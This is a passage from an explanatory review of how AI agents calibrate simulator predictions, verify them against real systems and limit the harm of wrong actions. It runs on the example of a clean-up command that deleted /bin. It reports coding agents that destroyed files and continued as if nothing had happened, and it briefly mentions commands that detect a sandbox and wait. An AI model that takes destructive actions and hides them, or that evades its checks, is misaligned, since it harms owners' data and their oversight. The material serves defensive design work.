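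Derner found a related problem with robots that must decide whether to execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. His system has a language model classify each instruction ten times and converts the votes into probabilities. The votes were often unanimous, and every unanimous vote for "clear" receives the same probability. If that probability is below the threshold for execution, the robot never executes a clear instruction. This happened with two of the six model set-ups he tested. On an outside benchmark, those two had an average loss of 0.49 per instruction when they relied on votes alone. Combining the votes with graded ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk reduced the losses to 0.13 and 0.09.

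The model can also state how confident it is. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Four models answered each question and then, in a separate pass, rated their confidence on a ten-point scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. The networks' internal activity contained more information than either measure, so developers who can read it may be able to build a better estimate than an agent can get by asking the model.

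The remaining approach is to train an error predictor, a model that estimates which predictions will turn out wrong, using past predictions and their actual outcomes. It can flag a simulator's predictions about running times, for example, as unreliable even when the simulator gives them high probabilities. But it will probably miss errors unlike those in its training data. Derner cites research in which corrections of this type made calibration worse in about a third of cases when they were fitted in one domain and applied in another.

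### How well the estimates track errors

The clearest evidence in favour of this view comes from simulated physical tasks. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model with 350 million parameters to predict video frames in 200 control tasks, such as moving a robot arm or playing an arcade game. They then computed three warning signals, none of which requires the right answer:

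- **Round-trip error.** The model turns its prediction into an image and encodes that image again. A large difference between the two encodings suggests that the predicted scene is unlike anything the model learned to represent.
- **Instability.** The model builds each prediction in several passes. If its answer is still changing in the later passes, the input has given it little to go on.
- **Variance between samples.** The model makes the same prediction from several random starting points, and the signal measures how far the results differ.

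Hansen and Wang divided each signal by the amount of movement in the scene, since fast scenes raise all three. On about 9,000 sequences not used in training, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in magnitude with rollout quality, with higher signal values corresponding to worse predictions. Errors were concentrated in situations with little training data.

On ten new tasks for which the model had no data, the round-trip signal averaged 3.9. It fell to 1.0 after the researchers trained the model further on 50 recordings of human play per task. They also used the signal to choose which data to collect. When the model planned actions on the new tasks, its average score rose from 0.28 to 0.33 with 50 recordings gathered this way, compared with 0.36 for recordings of expert behaviour.

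These results show that a model can detect unfamiliar situations, but the clean-up command failed in a familiar one. Scripts that delete files under `GITHUB_WORKSPACE` are common, and in most recorded runs the variable would have had its normal value. The simulator had no access to the variable's actual value in this case. Hansen and Wang list partial observability, where the model lacks some relevant information, among the conditions they have yet to test.

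Ko and colleagues tested a way to use a language simulator's confidence to decide when to check its predictions. Their agents write programs for machine-learning competitions, and running each program means training a model, which can take hours. MLE-World, a small language model that they trained on 497,056 recorded programs and their results, predicts what the terminal would print. Its first token indicates the type of outcome, such as a clean run or a particular error. If the probability of that token falls below a threshold, the agent runs the program for real. Otherwise, it usually accepts the prediction.

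On 1,700 new programs for the same 17 competitions, the predicted output matched the real one 77.9% of the time, and accuracy rose steadily with confidence. Checking only the low-confidence predictions reduced real running time by 30% to 40% under the five search strategies Ko and colleagues tried. Average competition results improved slightly under four strategies and fell slightly under the fifth, mostly within the margin of error. With one strategy, the researchers also tried skipping runs at random. Skipping by confidence took 19% less running time than random skipping for a similar result, so some of the saving came from the confidence estimate.

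The simulator predicted every syntax error correctly, since these are visible in the code. It did worst on programs that ran out of time, because running time also depends on the machine. On three competitions that Ko and colleagues left out of training, the share of correct outputs fell to 53.3%.

When a prediction has low confidence, MLE-World runs the action to find out what happens. That is reasonable when a failed run only wastes time. If the action is a payment or a deletion, the agent has to do something else, such as run a harmless query, ask the owner or refuse.

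### Calibration can improve without better judgement

Calibrated confidence estimates don't always help distinguish successes from failures. An agent that succeeds at 20% of its tasks and states 20% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but it gives its successful and failed attempts the same confidence. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often as the probability that a successful attempt receives higher confidence than a failed one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

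Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, measured both. He trained an agent, built on a language model with 7 billion parameters, to state at each step how likely it was to complete the whole task. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward for each statement includes

$$1 - (c - Y)^2$$

On average, this is highest when $c$ equals the true probability of success, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating.

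After the agent trained on ALFWorld, a game of household chores, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Hathidara attributes much of this to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence dropped from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, and only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The agent's confidence in the first three steps also became better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones, with discrimination rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

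He then separated two abilities that this score combines. The agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but it had not clearly become better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Discrimination between such attempts was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it. On TextWorld, another set of text games, this second ability did improve in the first few steps.

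Lookahead depends on the second ability because all the candidate actions belong to the same task. A confidence level that only reflects the task's difficulty would be about equal for every candidate. The agent could use it to decide whether to hand the task to a person, but not to choose an action. Hathidara's agent also estimates its own success, not whether a simulator's prediction is true.

His work also shows that token probabilities can mislead. Before the agent was trained on recorded sessions, they predicted success better than its stated confidence did. After training, they scored 0.40 on TextWorld and 0.43 on the shopping site WebShop, both below chance, meaning they tended to be higher on steps that led to failure. A signal that works for one version of a model can point the wrong way after further training, so developers have to measure it again each time.

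### From a reliable step to a reliable plan

An agent with a calibrated confidence for every step might multiply these values to estimate a whole plan's chance of success. Lin and colleagues show with a small example why this can fail. A plan has two steps that each succeed half the time, so a stated confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for both, and the product is 25%. But suppose one coin toss decides both steps. If both succeed on heads, the plan succeeds 50% of the time. If one needs heads and the other tails, the plan never succeeds, even though the confidence for each step is still 50%.

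In general, for two steps that succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and whose outcomes have correlation $\rho$,

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

Here $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of step $i$'s outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The product is right only if the correlation is zero. In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues found that a step was more likely to succeed if all earlier steps had, so the product of the steps' success rates underestimated the success rate of the whole sequence. They point out that this error cannot explain why an agent greatly overestimates its chances. Such an agent's confidence in the individual steps must also be wrong.

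One proposal is to check calibration for the whole task at fixed points during a run and to report each point separately. In a test with four models and up to 50 steps, this revealed overconfidence late in the runs that was hidden when all the steps were pooled. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number.

Another solution is to calibrate on whole sequences from the start. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, do this for a robot that simulates several movements and turns each predicted outcome into a sentence. A verifier model then picks the sentence that best fits the instruction, or "none of the above". Yuan and colleagues note that such verifiers are often overconfident even when the descriptions are perfect, so an accurate simulator alone would not be enough.

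They use conformal prediction, a method that replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. For each recorded sequence of decisions, they find the lowest probability that the verifier gave to any correct option at any step. They then choose a cut-off low enough that, for example, 90% of the sequences stay above it. When the robot is running, it keeps every option above the cut-off. If one movement remains, it acts. If several options remain, it asks the user what they meant, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks for help with the movement itself. The 90% applies to the whole sequence, so it doesn't have to be multiplied across steps. But it is an average over situations like the recorded ones, and it isn't guaranteed for an unfamiliar machine.

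### Planners find the simulator's mistakes

Critics of this view can object that a planner's search favors actions whose outcomes the simulator overestimates. The planner looks for the action with the best predicted outcome, and an action can rank first because it is good or because its prediction is too optimistic.

Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the simulator's score for each contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Even if each score is unbiased, the highest will exceed the true value by about $1.54\,\sigma$ on average, and the excess grows with more candidates. A fully calibrated forecaster would discount high scores accordingly. In practice, developers measure calibration on ordinary actions, while the planner selects exceptional ones, so a confidence level that is right in general can be too high for the actions the agent chooses.

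MOReL's penalty addresses this problem by discouraging uncertain actions. It cannot remove errors that all the networks share, and avoiding disagreement tends to push the planner toward those errors. Ko and colleagues use a more direct safeguard. Their agent always runs a program whose predicted score is the best so far, regardless of the simulator's confidence. The rule exists because the final submission needs a verified score, but it also tests the predictions that selection is most likely to have inflated.

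One of their search strategies does the opposite of MOReL and gives uncertain programs a bonus, since the simulator may have underestimated them. In a separate comparison, the agent reached an average competition percentile of 45.4 with the bonus and 38.6 without it. Exploring uncertain options makes sense when a mistake wastes only computing time, but an agent deciding between two irreversible actions should treat uncertainty as MOReL does, as a reason to avoid an action.

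### Doubt that stays in the reasoning

A further objection is that a simulator may produce a warning that never reaches the agent. Qwen-AgentWorld writes out its reasoning before each prediction, and its developers examined 129 of these texts. The word "Wait!" appeared 1,347 times, usually before a correction. In one command-line case, the prediction depended on random numbers generated from a fixed starting value. The real output was fully determined, but finding it required carrying out the generator's arithmetic, which the model wrote in its reasoning that it could not do in text.

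*Qwen-AgentWorld* presents this as "epistemic boundary awareness" and reports that the model then "falls back to format-only output rather than fabricating unknowable values". That is better than false precision, but the format of a predicted observation cannot convey the doubt by itself. Plausible digits in the output look like digits from a real run, and if the simulator leaves the values out, the agent may conclude that the program printed none. In either case, the most useful sentence is in the simulator's reasoning, which an agent that receives only the observation will not see.

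The simulator's training makes it hard to state uncertainty within the predicted observation. A real terminal never prints "this value cannot be determined", so a prediction containing those words would probably score lower on realism. Developers would need to add a separate field for uncertainty alongside the predicted text and reward the simulator for filling it in correctly.

### A useful flag for the clean-up command

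A confidence percentage would not have helped the agent that ran the clean-up command. The agent could have been highly and justifiably confident that the terminal would stay blank, because it would have done so whether or not the command did any damage.

Confidence in the outcome would have done little better. Suppose 1,000 machines run this command and the variable has its proper value on 990 of them. A simulator that predicts a 99% chance of a safe result is perfectly calibrated, but it predicts the same 99% for each of the ten machines that the command will damage. Better calibration would not help, because the simulator has no information that distinguishes those ten from the rest.

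The flag would have had to include the assumption, for example: "This result was predicted, not executed. It assumes that `GITHUB_WORKSPACE` points to the project folder, but nobody has read its value on this machine. If it is empty, the command deletes the contents of `/bin`." This flag doesn't need a probability. The agent can see from it which fact the prediction depends on and what happens if that fact is false.

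Simulators could help to find such assumptions. The planner in *D-World* can test a movement in several copies of its simulation with different physical parameters, and disagreement between the copies shows what the robot should find out before a delicate action. A text simulator could vary hidden facts in the same way. Qwen-AgentWorld already accepts instructions about the machine it imitates, for example that only 2 GB of disk space is free. An agent could request one prediction with the variable set and another with it empty. It would need to ask which files would disappear, because the terminal output would be the same in both cases. Choosing which facts to vary can be difficult because a command may depend on many, but it is easy here because the variable's name is in the command.

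## The case for checking against the real system before acting

Once an agent has found the fact a prediction depends on, it can check that fact directly. Supporters of grounding want to make this check compulsory. In their view, a prediction may suggest an action, but the agent should take that action only on the basis of something it has read from a real system or run in one. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for coding agents built on this principle: "Prediction proposes work, the main agent authorizes actions, and commit validation authorizes publication." Commit validation means checking the evidence left by a real run.

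Even a good simulator's predictions need to be checked against the real system, because some results depend on information the simulator never receives. In *AOSpec*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 1,921 recorded sessions of command-line agents. Many of the results that took longest to arrive depended on files, running processes or available resources that did not appear in the agent's context. They conclude that "environment-dependent outcomes demand execution, not prediction".

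### From a list of facts to the real result

Checks differ in how much they involve the real system, and the weakest only gives the simulator facts about the machine before it predicts. Imgrund and colleagues recommend including the current time, processor type, system load and operating system, with more facts available through tool calls. This helps when the simulator would otherwise describe a typical machine. In one of their examples, a command used the recently added `-A` option of the disk-usage program `du`. Both simulators they tested predicted success, but the test machine had an older version that rejected the option. A version number in the prompt might have prevented the error. But a list of facts covers only what somebody thought to include, and the simulator can still misapply it. The clean-up command would have gone wrong even if the simulator had known the processor, load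 and operating system.

A read-only query puts the question to the machine itself. Before running the clean-up command, the agent could have run this:

`printenv GITHUB_WORKSPACE`

On GitHub's service, the query prints the path of the project's folder. On the development machine it prints nothing, so the agent learns that the path in its delete command will start at the top of the file system. The query takes a fraction of a second and changes nothing. The agent has to run it in the same shell session as the delete command, because another session may have different variables. It also has to compare the result with the project's real location, because a variable can point to the wrong folder. Queries reveal only what the agent thinks to check. They are also of little help with a long script whose later steps depend on what its earlier steps do.

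In a dry run, a program prints what it would do instead of doing it. Many tools that copy or delete files have a dry-run option. The basic Unix delete command doesn't, but an agent can put `echo` in front of it. The shell then fills in the variables and prints the finished command, which in this case would have shown paths beginning with `/bin`. Dry runs are good at exposing a wrong target, but they miss problems that appear only when the program acts, such as a full disk. Even with `echo` in front, a command that sends its output to a file still causes the shell to overwrite that file.

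Checking a command without running it can still catch some errors. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that examines a shell command's syntax, whether the named tool exists, and whether the tool's help text lists the options used. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and tool checks alone caught half of all errors with no false alarms. But the program only tests whether a command can run, so it would have accepted the clean-up command, which was valid.

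Running the command in a copy shows its effects as well as its output. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes CAPER, which saves the state of a sandbox (an isolated environment) and runs the agent's shell command there. It then gives a language model a short report of what changed. If the model blocks the command, CAPER restores the files and gives the agent a reason. If the variable had also been missing in the sandbox, the clean-up command would have printed nothing, but the report would have listed the deleted system files.

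The best evidence of what an action did comes from reading the state back after each real step, for example by listing a folder after moving a file into it. This catches actions that silently did nothing, such as the attempt to open a door that an agent assumed had worked, and would also catch a tool that reported success without saving anything. However, the check comes after the action, so after the clean-up command it would only have confirmed that `/bin` was empty. *Cordon* (2026), which surveys safeguards for tool-using agents, describes the same trade-off. Early checks can block an action before it does damage, while later ones have more evidence of what happened but may be too late to prevent it.

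### Resolving a value and pinning it

A fact the agent reads can stop being true before the command runs. For values such as the date, Imgrund and colleagues propose that the agent look up the value, put it into the code it sends to the simulator, and make the real run use the same value.

An agent might plan to run a script that deletes backups more than 30 days old. It reads the date, writes it into the script in place of the instruction that looks it up, and uses the simulator to predict which backups the script would delete. If the agent approves the prediction, it runs the edited script. If it ran the original instead and midnight had passed since the prediction, the script would delete a day's backups that the prediction had not included. Imgrund and colleagues warn that unless the agent runs the edited script, simulation and reality diverge "exactly where the mitigation was meant to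 close the gap".

Random numbers work in much the same way. The simulator may need more than the seed, which is the random number generator's starting value, because Qwen-AgentWorld could not do the generator's arithmetic. It is safer for the agent to run the generator itself, give the simulator the resulting numbers, and have the real program use them too.

An agent can download a file once, give it to the simulator and use the same copy in the real run. But it cannot freeze the state of someone else's server or fix the order in which several processes on one machine will finish. In a test by Imgrund and colleagues, three background processes each wrote a letter to the same channel. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted XYZ, the order in the script, but the letters arrived as YXZ. Running the simulator several times may reveal that the result can vary, but language models are poor at imitating real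 randomness, so the spread of their answers is only a rough guide to how much the real result varies.

### Simulators written as programs

Pinning fixes the facts that go into a prediction. The simulator can still get the rules wrong, and in a rollout it has a chance to do so at every step. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, have a language model write the rules down once, as a program:

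$$\tau : S \times A \to S$$

The program $\tau$ calculates the next state from a state in the set $S$ and an action in the set $A$. A developer describes the variables, actions and rules in ordinary language, and lists invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state the program can reach. The framework accepts the program if it has valid syntax and the required inputs, and runs on a set of test cases in a sandbox without breaking an invariant. A second language model can also compare the program with the rules. Once accepted, the program is fixed and calculates every next state with the same code.

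Schwoebel and colleagues tested this on three small worlds that they could also program by hand: a software team's backlog of work and bugs, a shared orchard, and a triage queue. They ran eight sequences of 20 actions in each world. The generated programs matched the hand-written versions at every step of all 24 sequences. A language model that predicted each next state from the same rules made at least one mistake in every sequence. Its first mistake came after an average of 1.4 steps in the software world and 11.2 in the orchard.

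The result of 24 out of 24 is less broad than it seems, because the rollouts tested only three generated programs, one per world, and a correct program gets every rollout right. The worlds were also simple. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the programs were right on every test case with four interacting rules, 53% with eight, and 15% with sixteen.

Schwoebel and colleagues stress that passing the checks does not prove that the rules are right. A program can run smoothly, respect every invariant and still calculate the wrong number of bugs. When they used a weaker model to write the code, the checks accepted every program, though none was correct in all cases. They also compared several independently written programs, and disagreement with the majority exposed every error in 900 comparisons. But this method fails if all the programs contain the same misreading of an ambiguous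 rule.

The developer must also know the rules. When the language model had to infer them from recorded actions and results, its program was right on only 43% of test cases. A larger model did no better, because the recordings rarely included the situations that would reveal a subtle rule. Choosing informative actions helped more than using a larger model. With 108 candidate rules, a program that picked its own experiments identified the right one in all five trials, after 11.2 steps on average, while random actions failed to identify it in two of the five.

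A program that implements the rules of a Unix shell would have correctly expanded a missing variable to an empty string, but only if its starting state showed that the variable was missing. Even exact rules can produce a wrong prediction from a false starting state, so an agent with a verified program still needs the read-only query.

### Simulators that consult recorded evidence

For many real systems, nobody could write down a complete set of rules, but recordings of past sessions exist. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, from October 2026, introduces Trace2Env, a simulator for systems that developers can no longer run but whose past sessions they still have. It turns these recordings into a reference work containing the original observations, rules inferred from them, and links from each rule to its evidence. The simulator is an agent that looks up relevant entries before each prediction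 and keeps a separate record of the current session.

That separation guards against a common source of fabricated states. A recording may show how a terminal displays a file without showing that the same file exists now. Trace2Env therefore rates each entry it retrieves as supporting evidence, as uncertain, or as useful only for the format of the answer. It treats anything missing from its record of the session as unknown rather than absent.

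*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* tested whether plans made in a simulator worked in the real version of ALFWorld, a household game. An agent completed tasks in a simulation of the game, and the researchers then replayed its actions in the real one.

| Simulator | Success in simulation | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with ordinary instructions | 97% | 3% |
| Trace2Env | 88% | 85% |

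The agent succeeded 93% of the time when it worked in the real game from the start. In one case the ordinary simulator accepted a `put` command that the game does not support, and everything afterwards was based on a placement that had never happened. Trace2Env correctly predicted that nothing would happen, and the agent then found the command that worked. The gain was smaller in a set of science tasks, where success on replay rose from 45% to 60%. In a test on terminal commands, the original recordings improved predictions, but inferred rules alone did not.

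Trace2Env, however, has no connection to the live system. Its evidence is real but comes from other sessions, so under this view its answers are still only suggestions. WorldEvolver, the simulator in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), does have this connection. It retrieves real results of similar actions before predicting, and after each step it compares the prediction with what happened. A language model turns any mismatch into a written rule for later predictions. Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, extract facts from finished attempts for the same purpose, and claim no formal guarantees. Both methods can stop an agent from repeating a mistake, but neither prevents the first one, such as buying the wrong ticket.

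### Working ahead on a guess

Computer processors have long used speculative execution, in which a processor predicts which instructions will come next, runs them early, and keeps the results hidden until it confirms the prediction. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes the equivalent for agents. While a slow tool runs, the model predicts the tool's output and continues from that prediction. When the real output arrives, the program keeps the work done in the meantime if the prediction matches and discards it if not.

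The purpose is speed. Saberi, Rezaei and Feizi (2026), in *SpecHop*, give a formula for the share of time an agent could save at best, if it could recognise a correct prediction at once:

$$\frac{p\,(1-\alpha)}{1+\beta}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a prediction is right, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the time a prediction takes and the model's own working time, each as a fraction of the tool's time. If half the predictions are right, a prediction takes a tenth as long as the tool, and the model works half as long as the tool, the time saved is $0.5 \times 0.9 / 1.5$, or 30%. A worse predictor makes the agent slower but does not make its answers less accurate. Saberi and colleagues saved up to 40% in tests with web search and document retrieval, which read data without changing it.

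How safe this is depends on what counts as a match. The Auton framework allows differences within a set tolerance. Chen and colleagues require the predicted and real outputs to be identical, byte for byte. Liu and Kundu (2026) are more permissive in *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents*. A small model runs several steps ahead in a copy of the environment, and if the main model's next action matches the first of those steps, the program accepts the rest too. On AppWorld, this cut running time by 44.9%, with a small drop in completed tasks.

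Even identical output can be poor evidence, since the clean-up command prints nothing whether or not it does damage. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by basing the decision on a real run instead of on the prediction. In TomasuLLM, a small model drafts the next action and Qwen-AgentWorld predicts its result, so that drafting can continue. Meanwhile, the system runs each drafted action for real in a private copy of the files. It releases the result only if all of the following hold:

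- The main agent has now asked for exactly this action.
- The files that the action read have not changed since.
- The recorded output comes intact from the real run.
- The changes the action made can still be applied to the current state.

Qwen-AgentWorld's predictions matched the real results 65% of the time. When a prediction is wrong, TomasuLLM discards the drafts that relied on it. Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 of these decisions and found that the system never released a result it should have rejected. When $n$ trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, which is 0.075% here. They also planted 20 hidden faults, such as a file that changed after the action had read it, and the system stopped all of them. On 100 coding tasks, the agent solved 41.7% both with and without TomasuLLM, but worked 1.31 times as fast with it.

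This is strong evidence that an agent can use many wrong predictions without ever mistaking one for a result. But TomasuLLM guarantees only that the agent reaches the same state it would have reached without predictions. If the main agent asks for the clean-up command, TomasuLLM will run it. To prevent that, something has to judge the command's effects after the trial run and before the real one, as CAPER's approving model does.

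### A copy is not the original

A sandbox test is only as reliable as the sandbox's match to the real system. If a developer had built the sandbox to resemble GitHub's service, the clean-up command would have worked properly there, and the agent would have observed a real result on the wrong machine. The source label "observed" would be correct, so the label must also include which system the agent observed.

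Copying the actual machine is better and can be quick. Yu and colleagues measured 0.08 seconds to prepare a copy for a read-only action, 3 to 5.5 seconds for one that needs its own data, and 10 to 60 seconds for a full snapshot. But copying the files doesn't capture everything. Chen and colleagues treat two environments as the same if their file systems match, and leave out other inputs. *Shall We Approve?* points out that CAPER observes a single run, and that a command may behave differently the next time if it depends on the time or on chance. An attacker could also write a command that detects the sandbox and waits, or spread the harm over several commands that each look innocent. The isolation can also fail, and a later section describes a deletion that escaped a test copy.

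After a successful rehearsal in a copy of the system, an agent can run the same read-only queries on the copy and the real machine, and go ahead only if the results relevant to its planned action match.

### When the state changes after the check

Even a correct reading of the right machine can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Ordinary programs have long had this problem, but they usually act within a fraction of a second of checking, while an agent may think for ten seconds before acting.

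*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 tasks involving banking, travel, messages and office work. In 56 of them, a later step relied on something an earlier step had read. Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans only reduced the number of exposed plans from 55 to 53. Combining the check and the action into a single tool shortened the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

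Web pages can change on their own while an agent is planning. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe a news site where an advertisement loads over the button an agent is about to click. They tested ten browser agents on 14 cases of this kind, including price changes during planning, and every agent failed in some of them. Agents that select a button by its identity in the page's code were less vulnerable to shifting layouts than agents that click on a screen position, but all ten were vulnerable to price changes.

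One remedy is a program that watches the page while the agent plans and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. In 140 runs with one agent, it prevented every failure, while a warning in the agent's instructions made no difference. The page can still change in the roughly 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click, because browsers offer no way to do both in one step. The program also cancels for harmless changes, so a page that updates constantly could keep an agent from acting.

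Some systems let an agent build the check into the action. In a Unix shell, the agent could write the variable in the delete command as `${GITHUB_WORKSPACE:?}`. The shell then will not run the command if the variable is missing or empty, and no time passes between the check and the deletion. Similarly, a file edit that quotes the text it replaces fails with an error if that text is no longer there. Althoubi found that edits addressed by line number, in contrast, corrupted 99.1% of files when the text had shifted by a single line. Where a built-in check is available, it is better than a separate query because a false assumption produces an error message.

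### Actions that cannot be rehearsed

Grounding helps least with payments, messages and other actions that affect somebody else's system. The speculative systems do not run these actions in advance. TomasuLLM runs an irreversible action only when the main agent issues it, and Chen and colleagues exclude any effect they cannot isolate. CAPER's trial runs execute actions for real, so a network request made during one would go out before the approving model had received the report. *Shall We Approve?* therefore recommends redirecting such requests to a program that records them and returns placeholder responses.

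A dry run that substitutes a placeholder for the real reply shows what a command would send, which may be enough to notice a wrong recipient or amount. But whatever the command does after receiving the placeholder still depends on a predicted reply. The test modes of some payment services have the same limitation. They can confirm that a request has the right form, but not that the real account holds enough money or that the customer has not already paid.

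The agent can still check related facts, such as the balance, the recipient's details and the status of the invoice, but it cannot observe the payment itself before making it. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid such actions altogether, so in practice somebody has to accept the remaining risk. The agent can ask its owner to approve each payment, or the owner can decide beforehand how much a wrong payment may cost.

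## The case for limiting what a wrong action can destroy

Supporters of a fourth view assume that some false predictions will get past every check, so they want the owner to limit the harm an agent can do by acting on one. Imgrund and colleagues advise developers to treat both the agent and the simulator as untrusted, and to put limits on every part of the system. Six government cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain give similar advice about agents in general. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they tell organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

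If an action is right with probability $p$ and a wrong one causes a loss of $L$, the average loss is $(1-p)L$. Better predictions raise $p$, but backups and limits on permissions and spending lower $L$ even when nobody knows what $p$ is.

### Who can undo what, by when and at what cost

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an agent's action exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The agent must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone's help. And outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

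Many actions fail this test but can still be put right at a cost, such as the fee for cancelling a booking. *Revisable by Design* (2026) therefore defines an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation would be prohibitively expensive. An action can be irreversible for one party but not for another. After the clean-up command, the owner could reinstall the programs in `/bin`, but the agent might be unable to, because that folder holds the basic commands for copying files.

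| Action | Who can undo it | Until when | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | The agent or the owner, if a recycle bin, snapshot or backup holds a copy | Until the copy expires | Little, apart from any work newer than the copy |
| Dropping a database | An administrator with a backup | Until the backup expires | Downtime, plus any data newer than the backup |
| Sending an email | The sender, if the mail service delays delivery | Often a few seconds | Nothing during the delay; after it, the sender can only send a correction |
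| Paying by card | The merchant, through a refund, or the card issuer, after a dispute | Often weeks or months | Time and sometimes fees, with no certainty of success |
| Sending money on a blockchain | Only the recipient, by sending it back | No deadline, but also no right to a refund | The whole amount if the recipient refuses |

Blockchain transfers are the clearest case, since no bank acts as an intermediary. *What is Transaction Simulation, and How It Keeps You Safe*, a guide from the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ambire, warns users that these transactions are irreversible once executed.

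Undoing an action also gets harder as other people build on the result. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change it, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. A merge that removed only the agent's change worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. In a database test, the undo step dropped a table the agent had created, along with a row somebody else had added later. The database then matched its original state, so comparing the two would not have revealed the loss.

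An agent that believes a false prediction has no reason to hurry to repair the damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files. Among reports that showed how the agent reacted, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Among those that showed whether the owner could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss. People probably report serious losses more often than trivial ones, so permanent loss is likely to be less common among all mistakes.

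### When a check is worth making

Let $c$ be the cost of a check and $d$ the chance that it catches an error if there is one. The check is worth making when

$$d\,(1-p)\,L > c$$

Suppose an agent is about to pay a $4,000 invoice and is 98% confident that nobody has paid it yet. Looking up the invoice's status costs $0.05 and would reveal nine out of ten errors. On average the check saves $0.9 \times 0.02 \times 4000 = 72$ dollars. Skipping it would make sense only if the agent's confidence were above

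$$1 - \frac{0.05}{0.9 \times 4000} \approx 99.9986\%$$

If the agent could undo a wrong payment for $0.10, $L$ would be $0.10 and the same check would save less than a fifth of a cent, so it would not be worth making. This assumes somebody notices the mistake in time to undo the payment.

Derner similarly derives his robot's thresholds from penalties. He sets the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction at 20 and for asking an unnecessary question at 1. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot executes it only when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%.

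The rule's weak point is $p$, which a simulator may misstate. If the simulator reports 99.999% confidence, the agent skips the check under the rule. If such predictions are right only 98% of the time, each skipped check on a $4,000 payment loses $72 on average. An owner could hardly verify accuracy that high, because showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the threshold would take about 216,000 payments without a mistake.

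The rule often gives the same answer whatever $p$ is. For the $4,000 payment, the owner can require the check every time. For the payment that costs $0.10 to undo, the check isn't worth making even if the agent is wrong half the time. The estimate of $p$ matters for actions in between, but less so if the owner can lower $L$. The rule considers only average losses, so an owner whom a single loss would ruin should check more often than it implies.

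### Keeping a way back

The simplest way to make deletions reversible is to give the agent a delete tool that moves files to a store where they can be recovered for, say, 30 days. This works only if the agent can't bypass the tool, and an agent with shell access has many ways to do so. Zhong and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks the `rm` command does not stop an agent from deleting the same file through Python.

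YoloFS works at the level of the filesystem because the filesystem handles every change, whatever command makes it. It holds the agent's changes in a separate area and leaves the original files untouched. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state. Only the user can make the changes permanent. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and interrupted the user less.

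YoloFS would have kept the contents of `/bin` after the clean-up command. It can't take back a secret that the agent has read and passed on, so it blocks the agent's access to sensitive files until the user approves.

Backups protect against deletion only if the agent's credentials cannot delete them too. An agent that wrongly believes it is in a test system may delete the backups along with the database. Git has the same weakness because it keeps a project's history in an ordinary folder that the agent can erase. A backup that the agent cannot reach limits the loss to whatever changed after the last copy, which is at most about a day's data if backups run nightly. The owner also has to test restoring from the backup occasionally, because the belief that it works is also a prediction.

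Databases can undo changes more exactly. A program can group several changes into a transaction, then commit or roll back all of them together. But it can't roll back the transaction after the commit, and an agent may not know when the commit happens. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that committed each update before returning its result, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo. They also found that a documented way of undoing a Git commit did not restore the markers of an unfinished merge. An agent that takes more risk because it expects to be able to undo an action is relying on another unverified prediction.

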